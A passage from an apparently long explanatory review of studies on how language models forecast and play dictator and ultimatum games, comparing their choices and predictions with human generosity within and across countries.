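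The same instability may weaken a conclusion that the researchers later dropped. In the first draft, they wrote that GPT-4 underestimated both self-interest and inequity aversion, and they based the second claim on its low forecast for even splits. In the version published in 2025, which uses 106 sets of instructions, Capraro and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and GPT-4o underestimate self-interest and overestimate altruistic behaviour, and the abstract no longer mentions an underestimate of inequity aversion. The later conclusion seems safer, because a shortfall in even splits of 10 points in one set of games, and perhaps of only 2 or 3 in a larger one, is weak support for a general claim. The finding that the models forecast too much altruism and too little selfishness has held from the first version to the last, and from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

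### Which experiments draw larger gifts

GPT-4 did not tend to forecast more giving for the experiments in which people gave more. Capraro and colleagues list the observed and forecast averages for each experiment, and across the standard games in that list the correlation between the two is close to zero. If GPT-4's forecasts were 12 points too high every time, anyone could correct them by subtracting 12, but subtracting a fixed amount can't correct errors that vary from one experiment to the next.

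One Spanish experiment shows how this could happen. Participants gave 12% under the basic instructions and 31% under a version labelled "helping others". GPT-4 forecast 52.5% and 29.8% respectively, so it was almost exactly right about the second version but predicted that the label would decrease giving when it increased it. In an American experiment, people gave 59.6%, the largest average on the list, and GPT-4 forecast 17.5%.

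GPT-4's forecasts of mean giving were off by about 15 points on average, ignoring direction. Since the Wasserstein-1 distance can't be smaller than the error in the mean, the average distance between GPT-4's distributions and the real ones was also at least 15 points. Subtracting 12 points from every forecast would only reduce the average error to about 12 points. Using Engel's average of 28.3% as the forecast for every experiment, without reading the instructions, would have given an average error of about 7 points. Engel's average includes data from a few of the same experiments, which gives it a small unfair advantage, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

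Much of the worst error comes from one article by Kuang and Bicchieri, which tested how different moral words affect giving. In seven conditions, the instructions referred to a social norm, using words such as "should", "appropriate" and "approved". Participants in these seven gave 27% of their money on average, slightly less than the 29% in the control condition. GPT-4 forecast 41% for the control condition and an average of 72% for the seven. Its highest forecast was 80%, which is possible only if at least 60% of people give away more than half. GPT-4 appears to have predicted that people who read about a norm of generosity would obey it.

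The article accounts for 16 of the standard games on the list and about 40% of the total overestimate. Without it, GPT-4's average error would fall from roughly 12 points to 9, but its forecasts would still be clearly optimistic and the correlation would still be close to zero.

That correlation warrants some caution because the observed averages are measured with error and most lie between 20% and 45%, which left limited variation to forecast. GPT-4's replies also vary between attempts, and the researchers seem to have collected only one reply for each standard game. Averaging several might have produced forecasts that followed the experiments more closely, but it would not have removed the optimism, which already appears in an average over 94 replies.

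### When dictators may take, and when the verb changes

The eight games with taking, in which average giving can be negative, were a harder test. List and Bardsley had found that when taking is allowed, fewer people give anything and fewer give exactly half. GPT-4 correctly forecast both changes. In its forecasts, the share of people giving something fell from 77.4% in standard games to 55.5% in games with taking, and the share giving exactly half fell from 23.6% to 8.5%.

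When dictators could take money, GPT-4 forecast that they would give 17.6% on average, but they took 16.7%. This error of 34 points is nearly three times the error for standard games. The results for List's experiment suggest that GPT-4 correctly forecast that people give less when they can take money, but failed to forecast that they take a lot when allowed to. With an option to take $1, participants gave 6.6% on average, and the forecast was 15.5%. With an option to take $5, they took 49.6% on average, but GPT-4's forecast of giving rose to 32.0%.

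The six all-or-nothing games come from an experiment by Capraro and Vanzo. They had identical payoffs and differed only in the verb that described the choice. A dictator might be asked whether to "give" money to the other person, or whether to "steal" it from them. Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 for each forecast eight times and averaged the answers.

| Verb in the instructions | Left the receiver everything | GPT-4's forecast |
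|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5.0% | 36.9% |
| Give | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| Donate | 11.5% | 33.8% |
| Demand | 14.5% | 37.5% |
| Take | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Steal | 29.5% | 55.0% |

The correlation between GPT-4's forecasts and the actual results is 0.91, but the forecasts are too high in every row, by 25 points on average. For "boost", GPT-4 forecast more than seven times as many generous people as there were. Most of the correlation also comes from the "steal" row, and without it the correlation drops to about 0.5. GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would make people more generous, since few people want to think of themselves as stealing. It did not predict the other notable result, that "boost" produced less generosity than nearly every other verb.

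Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt formula, GPT-4 responded to the wording, and for "steal" its forecasts moved in the right direction and by a realistic amount. In Kuang and Bicchieri's experiment, however, responding to the wording of the norm messages ruined the forecasts. Sensitivity to wording seems to improve forecasts when the words change how an action looks and worsen them when the words tell people what they ought to do, but there is only one experiment of each kind to support this.

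Grouped by type of game, the error in the mean was 12 points when dictators could give any amount, 25 when they had to give all or nothing, and 34 when they could take. The forecasts were therefore poorly calibrated within groups. An adjustment based on the standard games would leave most of the error in the games with taking.

### How well people forecast each other

An overestimate of human generosity is less worrying if people make the same one. *Humans expect generosity* (Brañas-Garza, Rodriguez-Lara and Sanchez, 2016) reports a series of experiments in which participants in dictator games guessed what others would give. The experiments varied the stakes, the guesser's role and how close the players were to each other. Few participants expected the dictator to give nothing, and most expected an even split. Their guesses still closely matched the actual donations, and the paper concludes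 that people have a good grasp of how others behave.

The results depend on who is asked, though. In *Expected Behavior and Strategic Sophistication in the Dictator Game*, Rodriguez-Lara and Brañas-Garza found that receivers expected an even split, while 45% of dictators predicted that other dictators would give nothing and 40% predicted an even split. In another experiment, reported in *What do we expect of others?*, they had receivers guess what their own dictator and a dictator in another pair would give. Dictators, who guessed only after dividing their own money, predicted smaller donations from other dictators than receivers did.

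If 45% of dictators predict a gift of zero, the finding that few people do so doesn't hold for every group. Perhaps dictators who have just kept the money find it comfortable to believe that others do the same, or perhaps making the decision teaches them how tempting it is to keep it. Either way, people's forecasts of giving seem to depend partly on their own role in the game.

Dictators' guesses are a better comparison for GPT-4's forecasts than receivers' guesses, which may partly reflect hope. If nobody among the remaining 15% guessed more than half, the dictators' average guess was between 20% and 27.5%. That is a little below the 28% to 31% that people give in the large collections of experiments, and far below GPT-4's forecast of 42.4%. Receivers do seem optimistic, since most expect an even split, but only about a quarter of dictators made one in the experiments for which Capraro and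 colleagues had full distributions. However, overly hopeful receivers expect half the money, while GPT-4 overestimates giving mainly because it predicts too many people giving everything.

The comparison is limited because participants guessed a single gift, while GPT-4 estimated how the gifts of 1,000 people would be distributed. Someone who thinks that 40% of dictators give nothing and 30% give half may sensibly guess "nothing", so a collection of single guesses exaggerates the most common choices and leaves out the rare ones. These participants also did not forecast the experiments in the benchmark. A fair comparison would give people and models the same instructions and ask both for the whole distribution.

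### Better results on a different question

Language models have done much better at forecasting other experiments. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) assembled 70 survey experiments that had nationally representative American samples and plans registered in advance. The experiments covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. An effect here is the difference a treatment makes, such as how much more people support a policy after reading an argument for it. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the responses of a representative range of Americans in each condition and took the difference between conditions as its forecast. Many of the experiments had not been published when GPT-4's training data ended, so it can't have memorised those results.

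*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper from the same project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the forecast and actual values of 476 effects. These forecasts were at least as accurate as the human forecasts they were compared with.

This is consistent with the dictator-game results, even though the model is the same, because an effect is a difference between two conditions, and an error common to both disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose people give 30% in one version of a game and 35% in another, and a model forecasts 42% and 47%. Both forecasts are 12 points too high, but the forecast effect of 5 points is exactly right. A model could therefore consistently overestimate human generosity and still predict very well which message will increase donations.

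The correlation of 0.85 also doesn't show that the forecast effects were the right size, because doubling every forecast would leave it unchanged. Size hardly matters to a researcher choosing which of ten messages to test, who needs only the ranking, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a message will raise giving by 3 points or by 6. Errors in size can be large. GPT-4 forecast that the norm messages would add about 30 points to giving, and they added nothing.

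A constant overestimate of 12 points can't fully explain GPT-4's errors in the dictator game, because its forecasts would then correlate highly with the observed averages, and they have almost no correlation. The survey project and the dictator-game benchmark differ in other ways that may matter. The survey experiments mostly compare conditions within one study, where only the treatment changes, while the dictator games in the benchmark differ in country, stakes, wording and participants all at once. The survey project also combined many simulated responses for each condition instead of relying on one reply. And people in the dictator game decide about real money, which may be harder to predict from text than survey answers. There is no good evidence yet on which of these differences explains the gap.

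Training on the right data can improve forecasts of whole distributions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants. Their best model, which is small by current standards, produced distributions of responses that were 36% better aligned with the human ones in experiments left out of its training data. The improvement was 71% when the training data included some conditions of an experiment and the model forecast the others. Training can therefore remove at least some of the error in forecasts by models without it. However, these experiments come from across the social sciences, and the average gain may not apply to dictator-game giving.

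No one seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on any model from 2025 or 2026, so whether the newest models still overestimate giving is an open question. The second premise, that the error persists in newer models, has direct support only from the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models are much more capable in general, which is some reason to expect better forecasts, but GPT-4 got the numbers wrong even though it had already learned about the dictator game and cited research on altruism in its replies. The test would be easy to repeat, because Capraro and colleagues have made the instructions and the human results public, and a single pass takes 106 prompts.

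## What models choose when they play the game themselves

Forecasts from the newest models are missing, but researchers have had many models play the dictator game themselves. These experiments don't reliably show whether the optimistic bias persists, because a model's own choices can differ greatly from its forecasts of people's choices.

### Playing, role-playing and forecasting

Suppose a researcher tells a model that it has $10 and can share it with another participant, and the model replies that it gives $5. If the researcher didn't ask it to act as someone else, this is the model's own choice. It isn't a prediction of what people would do, so it can't be wrong about them. It is also weak evidence of altruism, since a model has no use for the money.

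When a model role-plays a person, its replies can be wrong. If 1,000 role-played gifts average 50% and people give 28%, the model has misrepresented people, much as an optimistic forecast would. Its replies also have to vary as answers do across a population. A model that always gives the most likely answer will fail at this, even if it could forecast every percentage correctly.

GPT-4's own gifts had a different pattern from the gifts it forecast. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), a version of GPT-4 played the dictator game and gave 49% on average, almost always close to half. GPT-4's forecasts in Capraro and colleagues' benchmark had a similar average, 42%, but it forecast that only 16% of people would give exactly half and that 22% would give everything. GPT-4 was therefore not simply predicting that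 people would do what it does.

A model's offer can differ from its account of what people offer, even within one reply. In an ultimatum game over 20 rupees, DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, wrote that proposers in experiments tend to offer 30–40%. It then offered 5 rupees, or 25%, although it was prompted to respond as if it were human.

Role-play is better evidence than a model's own choices on whether models can replace human raters, because role-playing a person and simulating a rater both succeed only if the model matches people. A model's own choices would matter if the same tendencies shaped its ratings, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

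### Half, nothing and nearly everything

The clearest evidence that models tend to split money equally comes from *Benevolent Dictators?* by Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025). They had eight models play the game themselves, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions, so that the result wouldn't depend on one phrasing, and gave each version to each model ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

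Most models usually gave half, whatever the setting. When they didn't, they tended to give more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen was the exception and kept the larger share more often than the others. Some results were unstable. Gemini gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and it gave a larger share as the amount rose, whereas people tend to give a smaller one.

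Polachek and colleagues found much more variety. They asked ten models to play as if they were human, at five stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees (about $0.24 to $2,400). Each model played about 300 times at each stake. In half of the games, the prompt said that the player already had 493 rupees. The table gives the average gift at three of the stakes and over all five. It uses the paper's model names, but the identifiers in the paper's appendix suggest that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Opus 4.5.

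| Model | 20 rupees | 2,000 rupees | 200,000 rupees | All five stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 42.7% | 47.3% | 46.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.8% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.7% | 12.7% | 46.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4% | 24.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
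| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.5% | 11.7% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

People give about 28% on average in Engel's collection of experiments. Five of the ten models gave more than that on average and five gave less, and the average across all of them is 25%. Newer models fall on both sides, with Sonnet 4.5 well above the human average and Opus 4.1 far below it. So the second premise, that the optimistic error persists in newer models and under other ways of asking, doesn't hold as a general rule here.

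The comparison with Engel's figure isn't quite fair, however, because the instructions told players that offering the minimum would let them leave with as much money as possible. This wording comes from a high-stakes ultimatum experiment in India by Andersen and colleagues, who chose it to elicit low offers. Their human proposers offered only 12% to 24%, depending on the stake, when around 40% is usual. No people played the dictator game with this wording, but they would probably have given less than Engel's 28%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave 22%, might then count as generous. The models that gave almost nothing may have been following the advice, and might give more without it.

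Other results in the study cast doubt on whether these choices reflect stable preferences. A proposer who worries about refusal should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, as in the dictator game, where the other player has no say. Only half of the models consistently did. GPT-4 gave 49% in the dictator game but offered about 22% in the ultimatum game. The ultimatum instructions include a longer argument that a low offer is sensible, which may explain the drop. The prompt already began with an instruction to respond as a human, yet repeating it at the end raised Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers by about 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by about 21, and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by about 7.

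Some models offer more than half even when they are bargaining. In a Becker Friedman Institute paper, Araujo and Uhlig tested six models on the ultimatum game with sums from $10 to $10,000. Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for a small Llama model, while people offer slightly more than 40%. Four of the models, including both Llamas, offered a smaller share as the sum grew.

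The paper also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person. The larger Llama's estimated offer to another AI from a $10 pot was about 92% when it played for itself and 20% when it advised someone. DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini also recommended lower offers than they made themselves, by 10 to 13 percentage points, while Gemma and Mistral hardly changed. Simulated feedback seems closer to advice than to play, since a rater judges answers written for somebody else. For some models, the offers they make when playing for themselves may therefore be a poor guide to what they would favour in an answer about a user's $1,000 bonus.

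The reasons models gave for offering more than half were mostly about avoiding refusal, although such offers look altruistic. In one reply, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 so that the responder would have enough incentive to accept. That is bad bargaining, because people rarely refuse an equal split. The paper rightly warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so a high offer could reflect kindness, a poor forecast of the responder, or neither.

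### The most common answer and the spread of answers

A model can match the average amount people give and still be a poor substitute for a population. At 2,000 rupees, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly 20% all 300 times, whereas the amounts given by 300 people would vary.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured this problem in current systems by comparing eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5, with human results from five games, among them the dictator and ultimatum games. Two of the games have two roles, so there are seven positions in all. Each model played each position 50 times.

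Saxena and colleagues also tested ten decision models. A decision model takes a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Its output looks like a forecast, although it is prompted to choose. For the games, they divided the possible amounts into ten equal ranges and had the models assign a probability to each.

They scored every system in two ways. One is a win rate. Draw one answer at random from the model and one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. If p is the share of people who choose an option and q is the share of the model's answers on it, then

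W = Σ q(k) × p(l), summed over all pairs of options k and l for which p(k) > p(l)

The other score is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which compares whole distributions. The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose 50% of people give nothing, 20% give a quarter and 30% give half. A model that always gives nothing wins 50% of the time, because it beats everyone who made a less common choice. A model that reproduced the human percentages would win only 31% of the time. But that model would have a distance of zero, while the model that always gives nothing has a distance of 20 points. Even a program that chose each of the three options equally often would have a distance of only 5 points.

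The language models behaved much like the model that always gives the most common answer. All of them had higher win rates than the four leading decision models, and several had higher win rates than people had against each other. The leading decision models were closer to the human distribution in 79 of 80 comparisons, and the other comparison showed no clear difference. The reported differences imply that every language model was 8 to 18 percentage points further from the human distribution than a program that gave all ten ranges the same probability.

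That is a poor result for the language models, but it doesn't mean the decision models are accurate. The best decision model was only 2.4 points closer to people's answers than equal probabilities were. Jev, one of the best-known decision models, was 7.2 points further away than equal probabilities when it chose among unordered ranges. Equal probabilities are hard to beat in these games because people's answers are sometimes spread almost evenly.

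Describing particular people to the models doesn't reliably restore the variety. In a separate test, Saxena and colleagues gave the models 1,000 profiles of real American survey respondents, which included age, sex, race, state, education and income, and asked how each household would react to an unexpected rise or fall in income. Only two of the eight models came closer to the real distribution of answers than giving every answer equal probability would, on a measure that heavily penalises leaving out answers that people give.

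The game results are averages over seven positions, so we can't tell from them whether current models give too much in the dictator game. The results also show that current models are still much less varied than people, the same weakness that Dubois and colleagues found in GPT-4 as a simulated rater. A rater model that reliably finds the majority's answer may be good enough for checking facts, but it would hide real disagreement about fair shares.

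### What alpha and beta say about models

The Fehr–Schmidt weights could in principle be used to compare models and people on the same scale. Alpha measures dislike of being behind, and beta measures dislike of being ahead. Ross and colleagues had older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, play both roles in the ultimatum game, and concluded that models generally had lower alphas and higher betas than people. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) used the same approach on Gemma 7B and found an alpha of 0.454 and a beta of 0.542. They describe this as the reverse of the human pattern, in which alpha is larger.

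The estimates of beta don't support that conclusion. Ross and colleagues calculated

alpha = s / (P − 2s) and beta = 1 − w

where P is the sum of money, s is the lowest offer that the model usually accepts and w is the average share that it offers. The formula for alpha follows from the Fehr–Schmidt model. But the formula for beta gives a proposer who offers nothing the highest possible score, 1, and a proposer who offers everything a score of 0. It therefore treats more generous models as less averse to being ahead. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 62% on average and GPT-4 offered 46%, which gives them betas of 0.38 and 0.54.

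The formula would be right if the player were choosing between keeping the whole sum P, with nothing for the other person, and having both receive an equal amount s. The player is indifferent when P − beta × P = s, so beta is 1 − s/P. A player who accepts a small s for the sake of equality has a high beta. An ultimatum offer isn't that kind of choice, and it also depends on the player's fear that the other person will refuse.

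Gemma's beta of 0.542 seems to have the same flaw. Corazzini and colleagues also derived it from the average offer, which was 46% to 48% in their versions of the game with male and female players. The alpha is doubtful for another reason. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, which should mean an alpha near zero. But the sums were only $2 to $10 and offers were in whole dollars, so the smallest positive offer could be a large share of the sum. A threshold of $1 gives an alpha of 0.125 when the sum is $10 and 1 when it is $3.

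Dictator-game choices are better evidence about beta, because the recipient cannot refuse. Under the linear Fehr–Schmidt model, giving half requires a beta of at least one half. GPT-4 gave half in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, as did most of Einwiller and colleagues' models most of the time. If those models also accept low offers, their betas exceed their alphas. DeepSeek-R1 and Opus 4.1 gave almost nothing, so their betas would be below one half.

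Alphas vary even more. In the Becker Friedman Institute's paper, each model was prompted for the lowest share it would accept, and applying the formula for alpha to those answers gives rough estimates.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest share accepted | Implied alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
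| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

The averages mix games against people with games against other models, and alpha rises steeply as the lowest acceptable share approaches one half, so the last two figures are especially uncertain. Still, four of the models have alphas well below the human average of 0.467 in Nunnari and Pozzi's collection, and two have alphas far above it, so a single set of weights for language models would describe few of them. No permitted pair of weights can explain offers above half.

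The contrast with people is also weaker than it sounds, because when people decide alone, as in a dictator game, their average beta exceeds their average alpha. A model with the same ordering may therefore resemble them quite closely.

### Where the generosity might come from

Language models learn first from human writing, and people may write more generously than they act. A base model has learned from that writing but has not yet been trained as an assistant, so it can help separate the effects of the two stages of training.

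In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026), Moon, Kang and colleagues had base models role-play participants in two American dictator-game studies about political parties. They generated long life-story interviews with invented people and matched each real participant with the most similar one. They used an assistant-trained model to help filter out inconsistent replies. Averaged over the four combinations of giver's and receiver's party, the people simulated by Mistral Small gave about a fifth more than the real participants in the 2014 study and about 5% less than those in the 2019 study. A model can therefore overestimate giving without assistant training, but this one didn't do so consistently.

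Assistant training is the most commonly suspected cause. Moon and colleagues argue that it weakens or removes negative human traits, so that simulated people all seem better than average. As evidence, they compare base and assistant-trained versions of several models on text that people wrote on Reddit. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, was typically 50% to 100% higher for the trained versions. This is good evidence that training makes models worse at predicting ordinary people's writing, but it doesn't measure how much the models give.

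The Becker Friedman Institute's paper also attributes offers above half to training on human feedback, which it suggests may overcorrect for politeness. Polachek and colleagues suspect that text from the internet, which heavily emphasizes fairness, leads models to give socially desirable answers. Einwiller and colleagues add that a model may have no self-interest, but concede that the possible causes are hard to isolate. These explanations are all conjectures, and none of the three studies ran the obvious test of comparing how much one model gives before and after assistant training.

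Einwiller and colleagues changed only the system prompt. The long system prompts written for DeepSeek's and Grok's assistants made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous. The one written for Claude had little effect on any model, and very short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" also changed little. Instructions written for an assistant can therefore increase giving, but just calling a model helpful doesn't seem to be enough.

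Models may also confuse what people should do with what people actually do. An equal split is the obvious fair answer, so this would explain why so many models give half. It could also explain why GPT-4 forecast such large gifts when the instructions mentioned a social norm. But it doesn't fit GPT-4's main forecasting error, which was to predict too few equal splits and too many gifts of the whole sum, because few people think fairness requires giving a stranger everything. Models' generous choices and optimistic forecasts may well have different causes.

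*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, the best experiment on what happens inside a model, tested the assistant-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. With a neutral prompt, the model gave 46.4% of the money. Calling it a generous decision maker raised this only to 49.1%, while calling it selfish lowered it to 22.1%, which is not far below what people give on average.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They picked the 2,048 features whose activity differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. While the model processed the generous prompt, they replaced the activity of some of these features with the values recorded under the selfish one. Doing this to 328 features that are more active in multi-step reasoning tasks cut giving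 by 10.3 percentage points. Changing a similar number of features linked to quick judgements cut it by 1.0 point, and changing randomly chosen features from the rest of the set cut it by 0.6 points.

Pushing the model's activity in the generous direction also changed its behaviour in other games. In the trust game, where one player invests money that grows and the other decides how much to return, the model's average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2%. Pushing in the selfish direction lowered it to 2.8%. The intervention barely changed answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't just making every number larger or smaller.

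The experiment shows that particular internal features influence giving and that the model uses some of them in several games. It doesn't show whether those features came from human text or assistant training, because the researchers changed the activity of a finished model and not its training. They also didn't test whether the same features affect the model's preference between two answers, which would matter most for simulated feedback.

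Step-by-step reasoning may reduce giving, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, gave nothing in almost every dictator game, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model nearly always gave half in Einwiller and colleagues' experiments. However, only DeepSeek-R1 was told that giving the minimum would earn it the most. Saxena and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running one small Qwen model with reasoning on and off, though its sampling settings also changed. With reasoning on, its answers over the seven positions were about 9 points closer to the human distribution and its win rate was 19 points higher, but these averages don't show whether it gave more or less.

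## Whether models capture differences between countries

The third premise is that models' errors extend to differences between countries. The dictator-game benchmark is a poor test of this because its experiments differed in many ways besides location, so a wrong forecast for one country may be unrelated to the country itself. A better test would ask people in many countries the same questions.

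### How much people differ from place to place

In the best-known comparison, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and forest farmers. Researchers have also run dictator games in a few of these societies. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) summarises the results for three societies where both games were played.

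| Society | Average gift, dictator game | Most common gift | Offers refused, ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 20–30% | 0–10% | 24% |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 41% | 50% | None |
| Orma (Kenya) | 40–50% | 50% | 4% |

The Hadza are hunter-gatherers with a strong ethic of sharing, but they gave the least. González Bonorino and colleagues mention tolerated theft as a possible explanation. Where resources are scarce and everyone expects a share, people may hold on to what they have while feeling entitled to part of what others have. That would explain both the small gifts and the frequent refusals. So a description of a culture's values can be a poor guide to how its members play.

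The refusals give a rough idea of how inequity aversion varies. Under the Fehr–Schmidt model, a responder who refuses 20% of the sum must have an alpha (dislike of being behind) above one third. Hadza responders refused 43% of offers of 20% or less, the Machiguenga of Peru refused about 10% of such offers, and the Tsimané refused none. This dislike therefore seems to differ a great deal between societies, although some refusals may reflect resentment of the proposer instead.

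The Global Preference Survey, conducted in 2012 as part of the Gallup World Poll, covers far more people. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 80,000 people, drawn from nationally representative samples in 76 countries. Together, these countries hold about 90% of the world's population.

Two of the survey's questions measure altruism. In one, people state how much they would donate to a good cause if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, or a comparable amount for their country. In the other, they rate from 0 to 10 how willing they are to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. The altruism score weights the donation at 0.54 and the rating at 0.46. The score measures generosity, but it can't be used to estimate alpha or beta because neither question involves a gap between two people's payoffs.

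Countries do differ on this score. Falk and colleagues compared every possible pair of countries, and the difference in altruism was statistically significant at the 1% level for 80% of them. The United States, Canada and Australia together averaged 0.26 standard deviations above the world mean, and Eastern Europe averaged 0.22 below it. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely values are spread, here among individuals worldwide.)

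But people within a country differ much more. Only 12.3% of the variation in altruism lies between countries. The standard deviation of country averages is a little over a third of the standard deviation among people within a typical country. Some of the variation within countries is probably measurement error, which mostly cancels out in a country's average, so the true share between countries may be somewhat larger. Even so, someone's country is a weak predictor of how generous they are.

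A single figure for each country also leaves out who receives the money. The University of Cologne's *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations* reports that people were more generous in countries with reliable and stable institutions. People from wealthier countries tended to be especially generous towards people from poorer ones, and generosity fell when two countries were in conflict. *Universalism* uses surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries to examine how altruism depends on the relationship between giver and receiver. It finds that people in countries with more universalist preferences also trust a wider circle of people. Both papers measure generosity. Other studies measure what people judge to be fair by having bystanders divide money between two strangers.

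### How far to trust the survey

Donating an imaginary 1,000 euros costs nothing, but the survey's designers chose questions whose answers predicted what people did with real money. They had checked this only with students in Germany. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. The students came to a laboratory twice, a week apart. In one session they played games for money, including a dictator game in which the recipient was a charity of their choice. In the other they answered the survey's altruism questions, so that the game was less likely to influence their answers.

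In every country, students who reported a larger imaginary donation also gave more in the paid game, and the relationship was about as strong as in Germany. Results for the self-rating varied more and were compatible with the German result only in China. Since the self-rating makes up almost half of the altruism score, the score is probably less reliable in some countries than in others.

This is good evidence that the survey can rank people within a country, but weaker evidence that it can rank countries, because Kosfeld and colleagues put the measures on a separate scale for each country before comparing them. If people rate their willingness to give relative to those around them, someone who answers 7 in one country might give no more than someone who answers 5 in another, even though survey answers and giving could still be strongly related within each country.

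In a separate comparison, the paid choices seemed to track national characteristics, such as corruption and human development, better than the survey answers did. The survey answers were better at predicting differences between individuals, such as gender and smoking. The comparison covered so few countries that it is only suggestive, but the survey may be a poor test of what models know about countries.

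Errors in the human data also limit how well any model can score, so a low correlation doesn't always mean the model's forecasts are poor. If half of the variation in the survey's country averages were error, even a perfect forecast of the true averages would correlate with the survey at only about 0.71.

### Models in place of 70,000 respondents

The preprint *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences: A Global Audit* repeats the survey with models in place of people. The researchers gave each model the age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive ability of about 70,000 of the original respondents, from 74 countries. The model then answered the survey's questions as each person, usually in the local language. The seven models produced eight sets of answers, because GPT-4o mini answered once in local languages and once in English.

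Agreement with the real respondents was modest for individuals and weaker for country averages. On altruism, people who scored higher in the models' answers also tended to score higher in the survey, in roughly nine out of ten countries for every set of answers. But the relationship was slight: on average across the models, each extra point of altruism in a model's answers went with an increase of less than 0.08 points in the real answers.

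Averaging usually improves agreement because individual errors cancel out, but it didn't help here. Noise in the averages isn't the reason, because when the researchers split each country's simulated respondents into two random halves, the country averages from the two halves correlated at 0.99. The models gave each country a very stable average that often didn't match the survey's.

A more likely explanation is that the models capture differences between kinds of people better than differences between countries. Controlling for age, gender and cognitive ability cut the relationship for altruism by more than half, from 0.075 to 0.034. Controlling for country left it about the same, at 0.082. Much of the models' limited accuracy therefore came from capturing patterns such as women reporting more altruism than men. That pattern is of little use for ranking countries, since most have about as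 many women as men.

The models exaggerated that gender difference. Women's altruism scores were 0.10 standard deviations above men's in the survey, but 0.24 to 0.45 above in seven of the eight sets of simulated answers. Part of the excess may come from measuring the gap in standard deviations. The models produced only about a tenth as many distinct altruism scores as people did, and if their scores also varied less, the same gap would be a larger number of standard deviations.

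The researchers also checked whether the simulated country averages reproduced relationships in the human data. In the survey, average altruism is slightly lower in countries whose land is better suited to agriculture, by two measures of suitability, and slightly higher in countries with stronger family ties. The table gives the correlation between average altruism and each measure.

| Source of answers | Agricultural suitability | Crop suitability | Family ties |
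|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini (English) | −0.16 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | −0.20 | −0.32 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.17 | −0.23 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.25 | −0.37 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.39 |

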